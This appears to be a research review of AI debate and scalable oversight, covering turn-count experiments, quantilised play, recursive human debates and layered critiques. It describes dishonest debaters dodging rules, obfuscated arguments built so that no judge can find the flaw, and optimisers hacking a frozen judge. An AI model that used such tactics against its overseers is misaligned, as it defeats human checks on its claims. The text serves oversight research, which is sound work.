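In the main experiment, the judge was trained during the debates. After each game, the researchers adjusted it slightly towards the true answer, and the debaters then played before the adjusted judge. Irving and colleagues had deliberately avoided this because it uses the correct answers that debate is supposed to make unnecessary. The 2026 researchers wanted a judge that took into account that its evidence came from two opponents, as the theory assumes. If debate helps only judges that treat the cells as a random sample, it may be working for a reason other than the one the theory gives.

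They tried three scoring rules. Under the asymmetric rule, the second debater only attacks the first debater's claim. Under the symmetric rule, it also names a class before any replies, and can name the same class as the first debater. Under the late-claim rule, it names its class after all four cells are visible.

Each debate judge had a shuffled control. This second judge received four cells that the debaters had chosen in the same way, but in random order and with no information about who had revealed which cell or when. If a debate judge does better than its control, the difference comes from the information about who revealed what. The table gives judge accuracy in percent.

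| Images and judge's view | Scoring rule | Debate, 2 turns | Debate, 4 turns | Control, 2 turns | Control, 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, claim hidden | Asymmetric | 92.3 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 73.7 |
| | Symmetric | 58.4 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| | Late claim | 87.8 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 72.5 |
| MNIST, claim shown | Asymmetric | 93.3 | 88.9 | 94.1 | 87.9 |
| | Symmetric | 94.0 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 88.1 |
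| | Late claim | 94.1 | 88.8 | 93.8 | 87.6 |
| Whitened FashionMNIST, claim shown | Asymmetric | 75.3 | 65.5 | 75.9 | 67.9 |
| | Symmetric | 76.1 | 67.5 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| | Late claim | 75.4 | 66.8 | 75.4 | 66.0 |

Judge accuracy was higher with two turns than with four in every row but one. In that row, the debaters usually named the same digit, so neither had anything to gain from the choice of cells. The cells the judge saw were effectively random, and its accuracy stayed near 58% at both lengths. Proposer accuracy, which the researchers call selection accuracy, still fell in that row, from 93.8% to 88.6%.

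When the judge could see the first debater's claim, it learned to accept that claim almost every time, so judge accuracy and proposer accuracy were nearly equal. The claims were still useful because training penalized the judge for accepting false claims that the cells could have disproved, which meant the debater usually did best by naming the true class.

The cells themselves must have become less informative to the judge in the longer game, because accuracy also fell for the control judges, who never knew who had revealed each cell. With the asymmetric rule and a hidden claim, the control judges lost 13.3 points between the short game and the long one, while the debate judge lost 7.1. Knowing who had revealed each cell added 5.3 points in the short game and 11.5 in the long one, so losing track of this information is unlikely to explain the debate judge's drop.

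A follow-up on whitened FashionMNIST makes it less likely that the drop came from too little training. With a larger judge and 50% more training passes, accuracy still fell from 71.7% with two turns to 63.8% with four. In another condition, the debaters could attach a one-bit signal to each cell, a very simple form of argument. The judge used these signals, but they mostly repeated the claim it could already see, and accuracy hardly changed at either length.

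The researchers found no clear explanation for the advantage of two turns. Their attempt to treat all the games equally may have caused it.

### Fewer candidate moves per turn

For each image, every game could use 1,296 judge evaluations to search for good moves. In the two-turn game, the program considered 36 random pairs of cells for the first debater and 36 replies to each, and 36 × 36 = 1,296. In the four-turn game, it considered only six random cells at each turn, since 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 is also 1,296. In general, with a total budget of B evaluations and d turns, the number of candidates per turn is

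B^(1/d),

so an eight-turn game would leave between two and three. Longer games therefore had weaker moves by design.

The two games are still not equal, even though six candidates for one cell and six for the next make 36 combinations. Those combinations reuse the same twelve cells, while 36 separate pairs draw on up to 72 different cells. Suppose each cell has a fixed value to the debater who shows it, and these values follow a bell curve. The best of 36 random pairs is worth about 3.0 standard deviations above average, while two cells, each the best of six, are worth about 2.5. The program also had a smaller sample for deciding which class to claim. Its search covered 0.37% of the possible two-turn games and 0.09% of the possible four-turn games.

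The follow-up experiment gives some direct evidence that a smaller search lowers accuracy. When the researchers cut an unopposed consultant's search from 1,296 sets of cells to 324, accuracy on whitened FashionMNIST fell from 76.6% to 73.6%. On CIFAR-10, a cut to 144 sets lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 44.9%. These losses are smaller than the drop of eight to ten points on whitened FashionMNIST between two and four turns, so the limited search may explain only part of that drop. But the consultant still compared complete sets of four cells, and choosing cells one at a time from six candidates could lower accuracy more.

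Giving the four-turn game 36 candidates at every turn would take about 1.7 million evaluations per image. Limiting the two-turn game instead would take far less computation. For each debater, the program could pick six random cells for the first slot and six for the second, then consider the 36 pairs they form. The total search would stay at 1,296 evaluations, and both games would choose from equally limited sets of cells. If the two-turn game still did better, a difference in those limits could not be the cause.

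### Exact play with a fixed judge

The researchers also ran games in which the program found the best move from every possible position. For these games, they used a judge trained on random cells and then frozen, as in 2018. They used the same judge for both game lengths and the asymmetric rule in all of these games.

With a fixed judge and perfect play, the first debater never scores lower with four turns than with two. It can plan to show the same two cells as in the short game. If the opponent reveals one of them first, the first debater saves a move. Otherwise it can keep to the plan or change its second cell after seeing the opponent's first. The opponent must choose its first cell before seeing the first debater's second, so any benefit from the extra turns goes to the first debater.

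The score measures the judge's confidence in the claim, not the judge's accuracy. But the first debater usually claims the true class, so accuracy should tend to rise with the number of turns, and it did on all six sets of images.

| Images | Random cells | Exact play, 2 turns | Exact play, 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
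| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 32.2% | 33.3% |

Proposer accuracy was almost the same at both lengths, differing by at most a third of a point. So the fall disappears when the search is complete, as it should if weak moves caused it. But the judge changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. A trained judge adapts to the debaters' habits, and it might learn to read the cells more easily in the short game for reasons unrelated to the search.

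The gains from two extra turns are small, between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Kovařík and Carey's theory suggests why. They consider evidence whose pieces are independent of each other, so that each one moves the judge's belief by a fixed amount, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Suppose the honest debater's two best cells are worth 2.0 and 1.5, and the liar's are worth 1.2 and 1.0. A judge who starts undecided ends at

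2.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.3,

or about 79% confidence in the truth. The result is the same whether the debaters show their cells in two turns or four, because neither has any reason to react to the other.

Extra turns can therefore help only when the value of one piece of evidence depends on another. Cells in an image reveal somewhat overlapping information, but a rebuttal depends entirely on the statement it answers, so being able to react should matter more in a real argument than in this game.

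### Setting the debaters' error rate

The 2026 researchers studied imperfect debaters using quantilisation, which limits how hard a program optimises. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) introduced it. A program told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its goal doesn't account for that harm. A quantiliser instead ranks its options and chooses at random from the top fraction q. If it starts from a uniform choice, it picks any option at most 1/q times as often as pure chance would. With q = 0.1, an option that comes up once in a thousand random choices comes up at most once in a hundred.

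In the image game, each debater ranks its possible moves and picks one of the best k at random. The value of a position to the first debater is then

V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k,

where v₁ to vₖ are the values of the positions that its k best moves lead to. When the second debater moves, the formula averages the k lowest values. Setting k to 1 gives exact play, and setting it to the number of available moves gives random play.

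This means k controls how often a debater errs at each step. If there are no ties, a debater misses its best move with probability 1 − 1/k, which is zero at k = 1 and one half at k = 2. The value lost by a miss depends on what the other moves are worth. Suppose the first debater has four moves worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The average value of its choice falls only from 0.9 to 0.8 at k = 2, and then to 0.55 at k = 4.

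The same k is also a looser limit in the long game. With k = 6, the first debater in the short game must choose from the best 1% of 630 pairs, while the first debater in the long game can choose from the best 17% of 36 single cells. Comparing the games at equal k would therefore give the long game much sloppier debaters.

The table shows proposer accuracy in percent for random play, exact play and the best setting in the range between them, inclusive. Both debaters use the same k. The random column is the same for both lengths.

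| Images | Random play | Best setting, 2 turns | Best setting, 4 turns | Exact play, 2 turns | Exact play, 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
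| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 44.7 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

Proposer accuracy barely depends on the number of turns, and surprisingly little on the quality of play. With random play in four-turn games on MNIST, the proposer is right 93.5% of the time. Under the no-repair model it would be wrong nearly every time, because four random moves are almost never all the best moves. In practice, a poor cell only weakens the evidence, and the program still claims the class that would score best on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Averaging over that many sets classifies images well, even though each set is weak evidence.

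Some error helps the proposer, whose accuracy on whitened CIFAR-10 is more than four points higher at the best setting than with exact play. A perfect optimiser finds the rare sets of cells that fool the frozen judge, while a quantiliser usually misses them. This judge hacking lowers accuracy much more with an unopposed consultant than in debate. On whitened MNIST, the consultant's accuracy falls from 94.7% with random play to 72.0% with exact play, while accuracy in exact debates stays at about 93%.

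Judge accuracy responds differently. On MNIST, it falls from 89.9% with exact four-turn play to 60.6% with random play, because the judge sees only the revealed cells, and badly chosen cells give it little information. With exact play, the judge is more accurate in four-turn games than in the shorter games on all six sets. But accuracy is the same at both lengths when play is random, because four random cells are equally informative however many turns it takes to reveal them.

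The effect of mistakes also depends on which debater makes them. A stronger second debater made the first debater's claims slightly more accurate on all six sets with two turns and on five with four turns, but it also made the cells harder for the judge to read, so judge accuracy fell. A stronger first debater raised judge accuracy. Averaging per-step error over both debaters would hide these opposite effects.

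The researchers point out an important weakness in quantilised play. Each player chooses some of its moves badly but predicts the rest of the game perfectly. When it ranks its options and chooses its claim, it accounts for exactly how random every later move will be, including its own. They add that this arguably makes the players less like people as the number of turns grows, because there is more of the game to predict.

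This probably understates how much errors would compound with real debaters. A person who chooses a weak line of argument usually hasn't allowed for the mistakes that will follow, and may have picked the wrong claim for the same reason. The trained-judge games come closer to this, since the program had to choose both its claim and its moves from a small sample of possible games. Experimenters could test the effect of poor foresight directly by having quantilised players rank their moves as if everyone would play perfectly from then on, and comparing two-turn games with four-turn games at the same q.

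## Recursive debates and layered critiques

In a recursive debate about a hard question, both debaters may be unable to find the best move, whereas in the image games a computer could work it out from every position. People who ran recursive debates in 2019 and 2020 encountered this problem, which is the main reason to expect accuracy to fall as debates add levels. Few experiments have tested whether it does. One compared claim trees with zero, one and two levels, and another tested up to three levels of critique. In both, the first level usually brought the largest gain, and the later changes were small enough to be due to chance.

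### Following one claim down

*Writeup*, published by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in 2020, reports on debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Debaters who understood physics well argued before judges who knew little about it, using questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short conceptual puzzles. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

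The first debates used free text and often failed, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore made the debates recursive. In each round, both debaters wrote a short argument of two to four claims and then objected to parts of the other's argument. Each could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, so each round went one level deeper. When the debate reached its depth limit, or no challenged objection remained, the judge settled the last dispute, and the winner of that dispute won the debate.

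Dishonest debaters found ways round these rules too, and the team kept adding new ones. Barnes and Christiano listed the main problems and fixes in *Debate update* at the end of 2020.

| What the dishonest debater did | The team's fix |
|---|---|
| Steered the debate away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and the next round must be about one of them |
| Made true claims that together suggested something false | A debater can move the debate to whether the claims support the answer |
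| Changed the meaning of a vague phrase between levels | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same pointless question | Choosing the next claim costs points |
| Claimed 99.99% certainty where 98% was honest | A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities |

Cross-examination dealt with arguments like one about a melting iceberg, in which the dishonest debater said that "the iceberg" displaced more water as its air escaped. This was true if "the iceberg" meant only the ice but false if it included the air, and the debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The new rule lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved just after the statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Human debaters can't be copied, so they instead went back and changed earlier moves when an answer surprised them.

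In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained why a penalty for choosing the claim to debate should favour honesty. An honest debater can accept the penalty at every level because exposing the opponent's mistake makes up for it. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument takes the same penalty but has no mistake to expose. The rule works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

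### A flaw that neither debater can find

That assumption failed when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. Barnes knew this argument had to be wrong but could not find the flaw.

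A variation on the debate about how many primes lie below 2²⁰ shows how such an obfuscated argument wins. In the original debate, Bob could beat Alice because he always knew which half of the range she had miscounted. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which he doesn't know this. Suppose that both debaters know the correct total but can count exactly only within blocks of 1,024 numbers and have to estimate anything larger. Alice claims a total that is 16 too high. She splits the range in half, estimates each half, and adjusts both estimates equally until they add up to her total. Bob has only the same estimates, so he has to guess which half to challenge.

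The same thing happens at each level, so after ten levels they reach one of 1,024 blocks. If Alice's 16 extra primes are in 16 different blocks, Bob's chance of reaching one of those blocks is 16/1,024, or 1 in 64. In any other block, the judge checks Alice's count, finds it correct and gives her the win.

More generally, if every claim splits into w subclaims and f of the claims at the bottom are false, a debater who can only guess finds a false one after d levels with probability

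f / w^d.

The chance of finding a flaw falls exponentially with the number of levels, but a flaw can be as hard to find in a wide argument as in a deep one. Splitting each claim into 32 subclaims over two levels produces 1,024 final claims, as many as splitting each claim in two over ten levels. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the protocol fails with only two levels if the first list contains one wrong answer that nobody can identify.

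Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build these arguments. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent challenges either part, the debater repeats the procedure one level down.

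### Why careful play does not help

A more careful debater makes fewer ordinary slips, such as misreading a passage. In the counting debate, though, once so few errors remain that only one half contains any, Bob takes the wrong branch half the time however careful he is. The loss follows the same kind of curve as in the accumulation model without repair, but Alice's argument sets the error rate. The judge may be right about the final claim, and someone checking each step of the path the debate followed could find no false statement below Alice's opening count, even though the verdict is wrong.

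Bob can tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, but Alice can say the same about an honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a long chain of claims, finds that the one it checks is correct, and hears one side warn of a hidden mistake. The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments either, because honest ones can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote two honest arguments for physics answers, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim at the bottom of the tree for the honest side to win.

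Repeating the debate does little to catch one false claim among a thousand, because finding it would mean checking most of the argument. Li and colleagues therefore let one debater, Bob, win by showing that the argument of the other, Alice, is too fragile. For example, if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Alice therefore has to offer an argument that holds even if a few of its claims are false.

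Even then, the number of queries needed to find a false claim grows at least in proportion to ρ^d, as Li and colleagues prove. Here d is the number of levels in the debate, and ρ measures how fragile each step is in the best available argument. The proof covers every protocol whose only information about human judgement comes from querying it. In the earlier example of a two-thirds majority, ρ is 4, so ρ^d reaches 1,024 at five levels.

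### Seen in practice but not counted

Barnes and Christiano report that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they published three of the argument trees. They give no accuracy figures by level. The team's earlier figure of more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes per judge, was a target, not a result.

A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. Barnes also told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the effect in experiments. The researchers had written several of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a practised debater could produce them.

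The debates therefore show that capable people can get stuck in this way, but not how often this happens or after how many levels. The topic also matters. Michael and colleagues' debaters had little trouble with such arguments, perhaps because they could usually find a mistake by rereading the story.

### Probabilities for every subclaim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

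1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and takes the debate down to that subclaim.
5. At the last level, human judgement settles the claim.

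The prover earns points when the estimator's figures at one level differ from those at the next, or from the final judgement, in the direction the prover named, and the estimator loses the same number.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers 20 subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 95% chance of being true while denying that all of them are true. To get a large reward, the prover would have to pick a subclaim for which 95% is badly wrong. But 19 of the 20 are true, so the estimate for the one it picks will usually be off by only five percentage points.

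Honest provers pay for this protection. The estimator can defeat a delicate argument by doubting many subclaims slightly, so the guarantee for honest provers covers only arguments that survive small changes in those probabilities. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks with the number of levels, as 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 it is 1/64 at two levels and 1/4,096 at five, and noise in training could easily drown out such a small signal. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in how the original preprint defined stability, the condition on small changes.)

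### A test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, one as the prover and the other as the estimator. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer to a QuALITY question was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash took the human's place at the last level, using a majority vote over several checks.

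Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned at every iteration from the stronger models' verdicts, and the prover at every fifth, which allows about 20 updates. Neither improved much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score (the squared gap between its probability and the truth) also fluctuated. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model remained almost flat.

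Guan and Hou conclude that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or making moves that carried no information. The measurements support the second description much better. The prover barely changed and usually lost, so it had not learned to exploit any weaknesses, and the researchers say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

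A transcript from a larger, three-billion-parameter model shows how poor the arguments were. The first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave estimates close to 50% for nearly everything, even though it had the story in its prompt.

The test provides almost no evidence about depth. Guan and Hou limited the number of levels to save computation but do not give the maximum. Their sample transcript goes down two levels, and they do not separate any results by level. They also do not report how often the final answers were correct, or how the protocol compared with direct answers and ordinary recursive debate, the two baselines in their design.

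Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because a protocol can reward honesty in theory without giving gradient-based training a usable path towards it. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters also failed to show clear learning, which gives the argument some support. But the run with the larger model lasted only 120 iterations and took four days. The theory also assumes a prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims, and these models could hardly write relevant subclaims. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the protocol does not by itself teach weak models to debate. It can't show whether capable models would learn to hide flaws from the estimator, and Guan and Hou did not test this with arguments containing planted flaws.

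### Judging every step separately

The research organisation Ought (2020) varied the number of levels of supporting argument and counted how many of the judges' verdicts were correct. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. With no levels, judges saw only this claim. With one level, they also saw supporting quotations. With two, the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

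Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people rated each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if all the steps passed. Unlike in a recursive debate, nobody had to choose one branch to follow, so no flaw could go unchecked because it was on another branch. But the number of steps grew quickly with depth. The 49 trees in the main analysis had 49 steps in total with one level and 207 with two.

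| Levels | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 of 51 (55%) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 33 of 51 (65%) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 34 of 49 (69%) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Accuracy rose, but the second level added only one correct verdict, and Ought says the results do not show whether one and two levels differ. Ought also chose the pass mark for each depth after seeing the data. With three other settings, accuracy at two levels was 67%, 59% and 55%, a wider spread than the gap between the depths. Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time.

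Requiring every step to pass makes depth risky for true claims. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a true claim with four steps passes only 66% of the time. A false claim also fails if judges reject any one of its steps, so deeper trees should catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, unless the pass mark becomes more lenient.

Some flaws lay in the link between two levels rather than in a subclaim. One expert wrote that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited about its spread. The reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. Under one setting, judges had overlooked missing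 evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

Ought expected deeper trees to help with true claims that judges had rejected. In six of twelve such cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree, for example when a review conveys approval over a whole paragraph without stating it. Ought hoped that trees with five levels would work reliably on a wider range of claims, but this experiment used only two.

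### Critiques of critiques

Layered critiques also add levels, but they don't require anyone to defend a side. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training on mathematical proofs already uses one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues tested layered critiques with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees, using 64 multiple-choice questions per task.

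At the first level, a person read two other people's answers, compared them and gave their own answer. At the second level, a person also read two first-level critiques, and at the third, two second-level critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level.

| Task | No critique | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading (CET-6) | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
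| School mathematics (GAOKAO) | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 91.2 |
| Chinese reading (GAOKAO) | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | – | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | – | 78.1 |
| Civil service test (KAOGONG) | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | – | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, but so did the amount of work behind each answer. A second-level critique draws on two answers and two critiques, so counting itself it takes five pieces of work. The researchers compared it with a majority vote among five independent answers, and with a vote among three critiques of the same two answers. They set up similar votes for the third level, which takes seven pieces.

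Most of the gain disappears when the deepest critiques are compared with the best of these votes, shown in the last column. The critiques led by 3.9 points on English, 2.6 on mathematics, 1.6 on the puzzles and 1.0 on the civil service test, and had no lead on Chinese. One question out of 64 is worth 1.6 points, so these leads come to about two questions or fewer. The critics did contribute something of their own, since they scored three to seven points higher than a simple vote among all the earlier answers and critiques they were shown. Organising the work in levels was useful, but perhaps little more so than taking a vote among several people.

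The researchers then replaced the earlier answers and critiques with output from Qwen2.5 models, and people acted only as the final critic. They used harder mathematics questions and TEM4, a language test for university students of English.

| Questions and model | AI's own answers | People unaided | People, level 1 | People, level 2 | People, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
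| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who read two of the model's answers did better than the model did on average in all four settings, even though the model outperformed unaided people. The third level, however, lowered accuracy in three settings, by 1, 3 and 2 questions out of 64, and raised it by 5 in the fourth, where the second level had lowered it. These changes are all within the range of chance, so the results do not identify a level at which accuracy peaks.

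This part of the study also doesn't compare its results with votes of equal effort. That comparison would have been especially useful here because the researchers had removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's answers varied between attempts, so a vote among several attempts might have been more accurate than a single answer, even without human help.

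### When models write every level

When models also acted as the final critic, they struggled to improve on the original answers at all three levels of critique. To see why, Wen and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the two answers or critiques the critic was given were right. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the critic then chose correctly.

| The critic's two inputs | Gemma2 9B: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Qwen2.5 14B: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
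|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3 | 46.5 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| Both wrong | 13.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Qwen was almost always right when both input answers were right, and almost never when both were wrong. When only one was right, it did little better than a coin toss. If half of the inputs are right and the two inputs are independent, the first-level figures imply about 53% accuracy after the critique. Extra levels hardly change the accuracy of such a critic, because it neither corrects shared mistakes nor adds many of its own. Gemma's first-level critiques were much less stable and went wrong in 36% of cases where both answers had been right. By the third level this had fallen to 7%, but Gemma had also nearly stopped correcting shared mistakes.

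Recursion can fail for simpler reasons in systems without an opponent. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested language models that work through a long text by writing code and calling further copies of a model on parts of it. Going from one level of calls to two lowered accuracy. When asked to find a number in a text, one model started explaining the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics. Models also returned raw code instead of an answer, and DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than twelve minutes on a single question. A more capable model could avoid mistakes like these, but an obfuscated argument can defeat a debater even if it makes no mistakes.

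## Discussion rounds among models that answer as a group

Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate in 2023. No model has to defend a side, so "group discussion" would be a better name. Several models answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a set number of rounds. The group then settles on an answer by vote, by agreement, or through another model that sums up the discussion.

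The number of rounds is easy to vary in group discussions, so many experiments have done so, but their results bear only indirectly on judged debate. When two debaters must defend two answers and one is right, one debater argues for the right answer until the end. In a group discussion, the right answer can disappear after one round if the only model that gave it switches to another answer. There may also be no judge, or the judge may be at least as capable as the other models. These studies therefore measure the accuracy of the group's answer rather than judge accuracy or proposer accuracy.

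### Accuracy as the rounds increase

In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had small versions of Llama-3 and Gemma-2 judge whether a character's behaviour in a short story was acceptable in a given country. Each model gave an answer, commented on the other's, and then decided. If they still disagreed, a larger Gemma-2 made the final decision.

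*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to judged debate. Models assessed responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A critic looked for safety violations in the response, a defender challenged the critic's claims, and a judge ruled. Qwen3-14B played all three roles in the sweep, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters. The critic and defender were also free to agree.

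In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), three small models answered harmful requests and revised their answers after reading one another's. A separate classifier marked each response as safe or unsafe. Some runs added a memory that stored written lessons from earlier mistakes and supplied the most relevant ones for each new request.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven test sets and took a majority vote either immediately or after discussion.

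| Measure | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural questions, accuracy (%) | – | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Safety judging, agreement with people (kappa) | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |
| Harmful requests, unsafe responses (%) | – | 36.8 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 26.4 |
| The same with memory (%) | – | 16.5 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Seven test sets, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy of vote (%) | 76.9 | – | 73.8 | 71.1 | – | 70.5 |
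| Seven test sets, Llama3.1-8B, accuracy of vote (%) | 72.4 | – | 69.3 | 67.9 | – | 67.6 |

(In the two rows on harmful requests, lower is better, and the first round consists of independent answers, so three rounds contain only two exchanges.)

One round gave the highest accuracy on the cultural questions, but the results span only 1.2 points, and with about 2,600 stories, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8. The larger Gemma-2 also scored 79.2% on its own, so the final figure is weak evidence about the effect of discussion. The accuracy of Llama-3's own answers did fall, from 66.5% after one round to 61.4% after two. Ki and colleagues attribute this to "dead loops" in which it stopped moving the discussion forward. Its accuracy then recovered slightly and ended at 63.1%, so mistakes don't seem to have accumulated from round to round.

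In Asad and colleagues' figures, the error rate with memory rises from 11.7% in three-round discussions to 18.0% in four-round ones, above where it started, though they describe it as levelling off after three rounds. The fourth round itself probably didn't cause the rise. The error rate pools responses from every round, so if the four-round discussions had simply continued the three-round ones, 37% of fourth-round responses would have to be unsafe, compared with 8.5% in the third. More likely, each length was a separate run with its own memory of its mistakes. A test of much larger models, without memory, measured the rate for each round separately. Over three rounds, unsafe responses fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4 and from 28.3% to 2.5% for DeepSeek R1.

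*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) ran a pilot on 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that most of the gain came between the first and fourth rounds. The share of unanimous answers levelled off at about the same time, and further rounds are unlikely to change an answer that every model already gives.

The best number of rounds seems to depend on the task. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) tested models that turn written problems into mathematical optimisation programs. On one set, a single round raised accuracy from 54.1% to 79.3%. Later rounds raised accuracy by up to three points on a harder set, but could lower it on simpler ones. *L-MAD* (2026) found that performance in legal reasoning declined gradually as rounds were added. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy mostly fluctuated or levelled off as rounds increased, but using six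 models instead of two raised it from 53.4% to 56.6% on a set of mathematics problems.

Discussions that stop when the models agree have the same problem as debates that the judge ends, because harder questions usually take longer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 24.3% of discussions ended after one round, and about 90% of those reached the right answer, compared with about 45% of the longer ones. The longer discussions still produced 61% of all the right answers.

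### A claim of error accumulation

Lin and colleagues conclude from their sweep that "over-debating introduces noise and error accumulation". Their measure, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would produce. If p₀ is the share of labels that match and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose people label 29% of responses unsafe, roughly the average across the attack methods in this benchmark, and the judge also labels 29% unsafe. Chance agreement is then 0.29² + 0.71², or about 0.59. If the judge matches the people on 89% of responses, kappa is 0.30/0.41, or about 0.73.

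The first round produced about three quarters of the total gain. From three rounds to five, kappa fell by 0.011. Under the same assumptions, that is just under half a percentage point of accuracy, or about 50 of the benchmark's 11,100 responses. If the two lengths had used independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.010. Using the same responses at both lengths makes the comparison more precise, but drawing them all from just 100 harmful requests makes it less precise. The study gives no error bars for the sweep.

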